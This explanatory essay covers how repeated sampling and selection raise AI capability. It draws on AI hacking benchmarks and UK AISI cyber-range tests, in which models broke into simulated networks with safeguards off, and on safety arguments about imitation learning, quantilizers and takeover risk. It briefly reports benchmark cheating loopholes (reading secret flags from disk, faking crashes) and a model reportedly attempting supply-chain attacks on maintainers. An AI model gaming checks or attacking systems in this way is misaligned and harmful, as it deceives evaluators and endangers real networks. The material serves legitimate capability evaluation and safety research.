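Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, measured how often a model's reports were right. He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code from the part of Linux that shares files over a network. The code contained a flaw he had already found by hand. He ran o3 on it 100 times, telling it what kind of flaw to look for and urging it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools, so it couldn't run the code.

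It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it.

At a success rate of 8%, nine runs give better than even odds of at least one correct report, and 100 runs make one almost certain. Choosing the correct report is the difficult part. A majority vote would have concluded that the code had no flaw, and of the 36 reports that claimed a flaw, 8 were right.

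Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But another report described a similar, real flaw that he hadn't known about. He estimated that there was about one useful report for every 50 useless ones. If each report takes half an hour to check, finding a real flaw takes a little over two hours at the first experiment's rate and about 25 hours at this experiment's rate.

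Heelan also learned from the new report that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. When he went back to the model's earlier reports, he found that it had made the same mistake in some and avoided it in others. A few attempts were therefore better than an expert's work on that point. But so many reports were wrong that Heelan doubted he would have read every one carefully enough to notice.

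In a reply to a reader, he said that it wouldn't matter if 99% of a model's output was nonsense as long as something could verify the rest. He compared using a model this way to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what goes wrong. A model that can run code can sometimes verify a flaw itself by producing an input that crashes the software. Some flaws make a program do the wrong thing without crashing, so a person may still need to check reports of them.

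### How two benchmarks confirm an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The models received the official fix for each flaw, which shows where the faulty code is. The benchmark breaks exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

Programs check all of these steps, with no language model as judge. To check for a crash, the grader runs the submission on both the flawed and the repaired versions of V8, since a crash in only the flawed version suggests that the submission triggered the right flaw. For the more advanced steps, the grader creates random values that a submission can read or change only if it has the control it is supposed to show. It repeats this three times with new values, and the submission must pass each time.

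A lucky guess is practically impossible, so a false pass would have to come from a loophole. Lee and Brumley closed two loopholes from early versions, one that let a submission read the secret values from disk and one that let it fake a crash. After each run, another program searches the records for signs of cheating.

Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Models could submit work for grading any number of times, and the benchmark counted the best result of the three runs. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each selected model reached each stage.

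| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained limited control | Ran their own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Of the nine models tested, only Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, reached the last stage in the main experiment. GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw when OpenAI's coding tool replaced the benchmark's software.

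Longer runs probably wouldn't have closed this gap, because the weaker models stopped making progress at many different points, often with plenty of turns left. More runs might have helped, but three per flaw are too few to tell. Opus 4.7 failed to reach the last stage in all 123 of its runs, which is consistent with an average success rate of up to about 2.4%, but also with a rate of zero, in which case more runs wouldn't help. If the rate were 1% on every flaw, 69 runs would give Opus 4.7 an even chance of beating a given flaw, at a cost of about $2,000. Mythos Preview's runs cost about $25,000 altogether, or $1,400 for each flaw it beat.

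The benchmark soon became too easy for newer models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a new version that used flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or GPT-6 Astra may have learned about the older ones in training.

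In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues used a larger and more varied set of 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. A model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an exploit. To prove success, it must submit a flag, a randomly generated secret that it can't obtain without unauthorised control of the target.

To score, an exploit must capture the flag through the intended flaw. After an exploit captures the flag, a judge, itself an AI agent, examines the whole record of the attempt and fails it if it used an easier flaw instead. This rule is necessary because the benchmark measures the ability to exploit particular flaws. The flag alone is a good enough test for an attacker, who would be happy with any flaw that works.

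With a limit of two hours, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. These results are for targets without their standard defences. Turning the defences on reduced success substantially, though some exploits still worked. The models' developers had also switched off their safeguards for the tests. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 couldn't complete any exploit from the standard prompt. GPT-6 Astra later scored 42.4% on the benchmark, according to noze.

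### What more tokens buy

A model can use extra tokens to make more attempts or to work longer on one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied longer attempts with Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens on self-contained hacking tasks.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent on each attempt, so every doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at around 5.4 points each. If the trend continued, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens.

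About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens to solve, but runs with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models with results on these tasks were still improving when they reached the limit.

The logarithmic pattern probably reflects the mix of task lengths. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Doubling the token budget therefore lets the agent complete tasks about twice as long. If a test has similar numbers of one-hour, two-hour and four-hour tasks, each doubling will add a similar number of successes.

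Independent attempts follow the coverage formula instead. In the illustration, 50 million tokens would be enough for 25 runs of 2 million each. If every task had a 5% chance of success per run, 25 runs would solve 72% of them, compared with 30% for one long run. But if the model always solved a few easy tasks and never solved the others, and the average was still 5%, 25 runs would solve only 5%. We can't tell from the average success rate which case is closer to the truth.

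Sampling more runs doesn't help if each run has too few tokens to finish the task. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even a thousand runs of 2 million tokens each would probably all have failed.

Long runs can also waste tokens, because the model may have made a fatal mistake or be following a hopeless idea. Irregular therefore suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $2 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $10 run 20% and a $60 run 30%. A success then costs $200, $50 and $200 on average, respectively, so the cheapest approach is to stop each run after $10 and start again. AISI and Irregular also found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first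 fell and then rose as the budget grew.

Better models gain more from the same increase in tokens. AISI estimated the length of the longest tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models.

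### A network that only the newer models could beat

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May 2026 on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The networks had no defenders, and the models started with access to them. In runs of up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

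More attempts can make up for a 30% success rate in a simulation. Two attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and nine give 96%.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

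GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

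The test conditions favoured the models, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The models' safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they in effect started with an attacker's foothold inside the network.

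Having no internet access made the test harder for the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer possible ways in but also less to search. AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. Sol's failures are less conclusive, because even twelve failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%. Thesis9 also notes that AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Many more attempts might therefore have produced a success, though the newer models succeeded without them.

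### Separate attempts and trial and error

Most of the exploit experiments let a model learn from failures within a single run, so their results combine selection with trial and error.

| Test | Separate runs | Feedback during a run | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan's search for flaws | 100 | None | How often a report is right |
| Heelan's exploit scenarios | 10 for each agent | The agent can run and debug its work | Whether any run succeeds |
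| ExploitBench | 3 at each flaw | Unlimited grading | The best of three runs |
| AISI's self-contained tasks | 5 at each task | Whether the task is complete | Average success at each budget |
| Zero Energy | 12 for each Astra model | How the network responds | The share of completed runs that succeed |

Heelan's search for flaws is the closest to pure best-of-n, because the runs were independent and the model received no feedback. The runs found a real flaw that an expert had missed, but a person had to pick it out.

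In ExploitBench, the retries added some reliability. On the flaws where Mythos Preview reached the last stage, it typically did so in two of its three runs. Within each run, though, it could try a step, have it graded and build on whatever worked. Its successful runs usually took 110 to 200 turns. Three hundred independent one-turn attempts would probably fail, because none could build on another's progress.

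The Zero Energy results involved no selection between runs, since nearly every run succeeded. Within a run, the Astra models formed hypotheses, did experiments and built their own tools. Constantin says AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. A 15-hour run like this contains many small attempts, and the network's response shows which ones worked. The speed and accuracy of that feedback matter, but the model also has to decide what to try next, which a selector can't do.

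More attempts and better models are therefore only partly interchangeable. An attacker with a private copy of the target can run a weak model many times, provided that it sometimes succeeds and each run is long enough to finish the task. On a live network, a model that succeeds 90% of the time is much more useful than one that needs twenty attempts to reach the same odds, because failed attempts may reveal the attacker.

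The tests don't show how these models compare with skilled people. Some news coverage contrasted the fastest Zero Energy run, at just over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing the test with creating it. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network with the same starting access.

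## How far selection can climb

Selection can return only what the imitator produces, so its gains depend on how often the imitator produces good enough work. The gains can be much larger when a selector can choose among single steps instead of whole attempts.

### What the copy leaves out

An imitator may not do everything its demonstrators do. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in robots that learn by copying. The simplest kind of copy matches how often the demonstrator took each action in each situation in the data. Suppose a person steering a robot reverses out of a certain corner 5% of the time, and the data contain 20 visits to that corner. There is about a 36% chance that the person reverses in none of them, in which case the copy never reverses either, however many attempts it makes. The paper proves that with too few demonstrations,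 for some tasks, at least half the time, no way of choosing among the copied actions comes close to the demonstrator's results.

An imitator can also reproduce an action too rarely. If it takes the action with only a tenth of the demonstrator's probability, the action takes ten times as many attempts to appear on average, such as 200 instead of 20.

Mixing in random actions restores the missing ones, but adding enough to help would make the robot clumsy everywhere. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety where the data leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. In the simple counting case, they add one to each action's count before calculating its probability. With four possible actions, one that never appears in 20 demonstrations gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%, while one that never appears in 2,000 gets about 0.05%. The method then mixes a share of this adjusted distribution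 into the ordinary imitation policy.

In a test of best-of-n on three simulated tasks, with a selector trained on 2,000 practice runs, success rose from 68.1% to 81.3% on the first task and from 76.9% to 84.5% on the second. On the third it went from 54.4% to 56.8%, which is within the margin of error.

A language model has far more data than a robot, and it wouldn't give a technique missing from that data a probability of zero. But skilled attackers presumably keep some of their methods out of public writing, and a model that has never read about these methods may produce them too rarely for them to turn up in any practical number of attempts.

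### Ten billion attempts or a hundred

Long tasks are hard for best-of-n because every step has to go right in the same attempt. If a task has ten steps and the imitator gets each one right 10% of the time, a whole attempt succeeds once in 10 billion tries. But if a test can check each step, the program can repeat the first step until it works, keep the result and move on to the second. Each step takes ten attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 100 single-step attempts.

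In general, k steps with a success rate of p each take (1/p)^k whole attempts on average, but only k/p attempts at single steps.

| Task | Whole attempts needed | Step attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 50% each | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 steps at 10% each | 10 billion | 100 |
| 30 steps at 50% each | 1.1 billion | 60 |
| 100 steps at 90% each | 38,000 | 111 |

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, but that limit applies to each choice separately. Choosing the best of ten attempts at each of ten steps can make a complete sequence up to 10 billion times as likely.

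The program must also be able to return to the point before a failed step, which is often impossible on a live network.

### What AlphaGo used people for

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, combined copying with step-by-step selection and beat the European champion five games to none. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they built the program.

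AlphaGo's developers first trained a network on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. It predicted the players' next move correctly 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. This second network beat the first in more than 80% of their games. A third, the value network, learned to estimate from a position who would win.

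To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations of how the game might continue:

1. At each position, the program picked the move with the best combination of results so far and a bonus. The bonus was larger for moves that the first network thought a person would play, and it shrank each time the program tried the move.
2. On reaching a new position, the program scored it with the value network and by quickly playing out the rest of the game.
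3. It used the score to update its estimates for all the moves that had led there.
4. At the end, it played the move it had tried most often.

The search worked better when the network that copied people suggested the moves than when the stronger, self-trained network did. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier chess example, in which a lower temperature improved the average move but made the winning sacrifice rarer.

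By contrast, the value network, which judges positions, worked better when it learned from the stronger network's games. Training it on the human games had also failed because positions from the same game are so alike that the network memorised results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When it was trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, the two errors were nearly equal, at about 0.23.

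AlphaGo therefore shows that an imitator's suggestions can be good enough for play far above the level of the people it copied, but not that copying people can also produce the selector. Go is also unusually easy for this kind of search, because a program can simulate any move exactly, undo it without consequence and always determine who won.

### When steps are hard to check

Few tasks allow a perfect check of every step. The table is for the earlier task with ten steps at 10% each, assuming that the step test accepts all good steps but also some bad ones. A bad step ruins the sequence, but the failure doesn't show until a reliable test checks the finished work.

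| Bad steps accepted | Chance that all ten accepted steps are good | Step attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 |
| 1% | 42% | 217 |
| 10% | 0.16% | 32,000 |
| All (no step test) | 1 in 10 billion | 100 billion |

A rough check on each step is far better than none, as long as a final test can recognise a successful sequence. In the third row, the program would return a ruined sequence more than 99% of the time without that test.

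A step can also be correct without helping, as when an attacker breaks into a computer that connects to nothing useful. AlphaGo addressed this with a value network that estimated how the game would end, but such estimates are hard to get outside games. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used step scores to train agents. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, they could calculate the exact value of every move, and rewarding agents based on those values made them much more reliable when they had few turns. On a test of using software tools, where steps could not be scored exactly, methods that estimated each step's contribution did about as well as rewarding only the final result.

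### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Rewarding only the final result is the usual alternative to checking steps. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new. If it only makes rare successes common, it has the same effect as best-of-n, except that the selection happens during training.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models' coverage before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% after 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training made correct solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems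 the model could solve.

A base model might get some answers right by luck over so many attempts. To check, the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 school mathematics problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve.

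Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion from 20 released models. Yang divided each model's improvement into finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems the base model could not. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The trained model alone had solved 144 physics problems, but further sampling or reading confirmed the difference in just 3.5% of them. However, these base models had already learned long reasoning by distillation, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. Yang also cites 2025 work reporting that much longer training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

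#### A few decisions in a long answer

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest version of the "nothing new" view, that training only makes a model favour answers to which it already assigned high probability. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. A sampling method that favours the base model's high-probability answers did no better than always taking the most likely token.

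They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in a typical answer, and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the improvement.

The combination also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Here the trained model acted much like a step-by-step selector, correcting the base model only at a few important points. The experiment doesn't rule out the base model making the same choices by chance, but it would have to make many of them in one answer.

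#### Agents that recover from mistakes

The evidence for new ability is stronger in tasks with many turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of turns in each. It found that reinforcement learning extended what agents could do when a task required them to combine several uses of a tool. The gain came mainly from better reasoning about the information they retrieved. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues instead that the base model's limits remain largely in place, partly because agents have many possible actions and few rewards.

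Zhu and colleagues found that trained agents, unlike the models in Yue's tests, stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose. Yet the trained agents' individual steps were no better. When both models faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on a programming task and 42.8% on FrozenLake. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

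Recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance, at each of a task's 30 steps, of making a mistake that causes it to fail unless repaired. If it repairs none of them, it finishes the task about 4% of the time. If it learns to repair four out of five, it finishes about 55% of the time, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

The base model gave the trained agent's individual actions fairly normal probabilities, but it gave whole successful runs vastly lower probabilities than the trained agent did. This comparison exaggerates the difference in ability because it uses the probability of a run's exact wording, and many differently worded runs would also have succeeded. Still, the result fits how probabilities multiply over a long task, since a model can be capable of every step and almost never complete them all in one run.

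The trained agents' advantage also depended on having enough turns. With only a few, it shrank and sometimes reversed. An attacker at risk of detection on a live network might face a similar limit.

#### Why both sides can be right

Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes. A common method samples a group of attempts at each problem and rewards the ones that did better than the rest. If all the attempts fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 0.1% and groups of 16, about 98% of groups contain no success.

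*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a way around this. The researchers found problems at the edge of what the model could solve and gave it a little help from a teacher on a small number of them. Once some attempts succeeded, ordinary reinforcement learning could reinforce the new approach. This improved coverage at 256 attempts more consistently than reinforcement learning alone, although some of the improvement came from the teacher's help.

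*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, concludes that the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. Training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. That seems the best reading of the results so far. Each skill that becomes reliable can also bring harder problems within reach of the next round of training, so small gains could add up to a large one.

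### How much attack skill selection explains

These experiments concern mathematics, physics, programming and tool use, mostly with small open models. Applying their results to the hacking skill of the leading models takes some guesswork.

Imitation plus selection could plausibly explain much of a model's skill at short tasks with a reliable test. On these tasks, reinforcement learning seems mainly to help a model succeed in one attempt where it previously needed many. A patient attacker with a base model and a good test might therefore get much the same results by making more attempts.

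Selection among runs is a poor explanation for long intrusions. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network without it. If a run took 100 steps, each of which a base model would get right 90% of the time, the base model would need about 38,000 runs for one success. At prices close to Astra's, those runs would cost millions of dollars. Selection must have happened during training or within each run. Zhu's results suggest that training also teaches agents to recover from mistakes, which goes beyond selecting lucky attempts.

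The leading models also learn from synthetic data written by other models. According to Yue, this kind of training can add abilities that would not have appeared in a model's own attempts. A direct test would take a model before reinforcement learning and give it thousands of attempts at the same exploits as the finished model. None of the exploit tests described earlier made that comparison.

### The argument that imitators are safe

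Selection may also limit how badly things can go, if it can return only what an imitator might have done anyway. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they had that control. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

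Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments. In one, Yudkowsky argues that good prediction may require a part of the model to decide what to think about, and that this part might seek power over the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its actions have no effects outside that computation, so it would have no reason to look for any. Their reply depends on training favouring simple explanations, which they treat as common ground.

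The argument doesn't cover phishing or hacking, because people do both. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators and think some other kinds of AI are dangerous. Whether the argument extends to an imitator with a selector depends on how much the selector can change the imitator's output.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented at a 2016 workshop, limits how much selection can increase expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as what a person might do, and picks one at random from the top few percent. Choosing from the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if the ranking ignores harm entirely. For the top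 1%, the limit is 100 times.

Best-of-n also limits the risk of disaster, to at most n times the risk of a single attempt. But Taylor proves that a quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top fraction of attempts, makes the best use of any given limit. When the limit is ten times, the best of ten attempts outranks about 91% of all attempts on average, while a random choice from the top tenth outranks 95%.

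One simple precaution is to pick at random from the best 100 of 1,000 attempts instead of taking the top one. The result still outranks about 95% of attempts on average, and the risk is at most 10 times that of a single random attempt, instead of up to 1,000 times.

For either method to guarantee safety, four things have to be true:

1. The imitator rarely produces a disastrous attempt.
2. The multiplier is small compared with how rare disasters are.
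3. Selection happens only once in producing a piece of work.
4. The imitator stays the same afterwards.

#### Is the imitator close enough to a person?

The multiplier applies to the imitator's rate of disasters, which may be higher than a person's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) raises this objection to a common safety measure, which penalizes a model during training for moving too far from an imitator. Limited data can't rule out that a person would take some unusual action, so an imitator trained on that data has to give the action a meaningful probability.

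Suppose an imitator has seen 1,000 demonstrations, none of them disastrous, and estimates the chance of a disaster as about one in 1,000. The human demonstrator's real rate might be one in a billion. If the selector scores the disastrous action highest, best-of-1,000 will return it about 63% of the time.

Trying to make selection more powerful can make this worse. Wagenmaker's method gives extra probability to actions that never appeared in the data, including harmful ones, because one of them might be useful. One proposed remedy is an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but the exact version would take too much computation to run, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* notes that researchers can't yet test the idea properly.

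#### When the multiplier grows

If an imitator causes a disaster once in a million attempts, best-of-10,000 sampling causes one at most 1% of the time, and for best-of-1,000,000 the bound rises to 100%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the multiplier, here n, as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it up, while the risk rises until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its error. The rate of a one-in-a-million disaster is very hard to measure.

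Choosing at every step is worse, because the steps' multipliers compound. Ten attempts at each of ten steps give a limit of 10 billion, the same factor that made the long task possible. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. To keep the overall limit at ten, a program with ten steps could make each action at most about 1.26 times as likely, which means choosing at random from the top 79%, a very weak form of selection. This guarantee therefore can't help with a long task that needs a multiplier of billions.

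#### Training on the winners

Developers often keep the best attempts and train the next model on them. If each new model copies them perfectly and the selector's ranking stays the same, three rounds of best-of-ten have the same effect as one round of best-of-1,000, and six rounds match best-of-a-million. With a perfect selector, a single-attempt success rate of 1% rises to about 10% after one round, 63% after two and more than 99.99% after three.

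A later version of AlphaGo used a loop like this. It trained its network to copy the choices made by its own search, which were usually much stronger than the network's, and then searched again with the improved network. A loop like this that starts from an imitator can soon surpass the demonstrators, but the selector's mistakes build up in the same way as its good choices. Wahi points out that training can turn very unlikely behaviour into something a model does readily on many different tasks.

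The loop cannot reinforce a skill that never appears among the selected samples, and the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed can remove rare solutions that would have been needed in a later round. A new source of variety, such as a teacher or a fresh set of problems, can help with both limits.

A quantilizer alone does not protect against this loop. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same restriction when it improves itself or builds a successor. Anyone relying on the bound would have to multiply the factors from every step and every round of training since the original imitator, and stop well before the product reached one divided by the imitator's rate of disasters.
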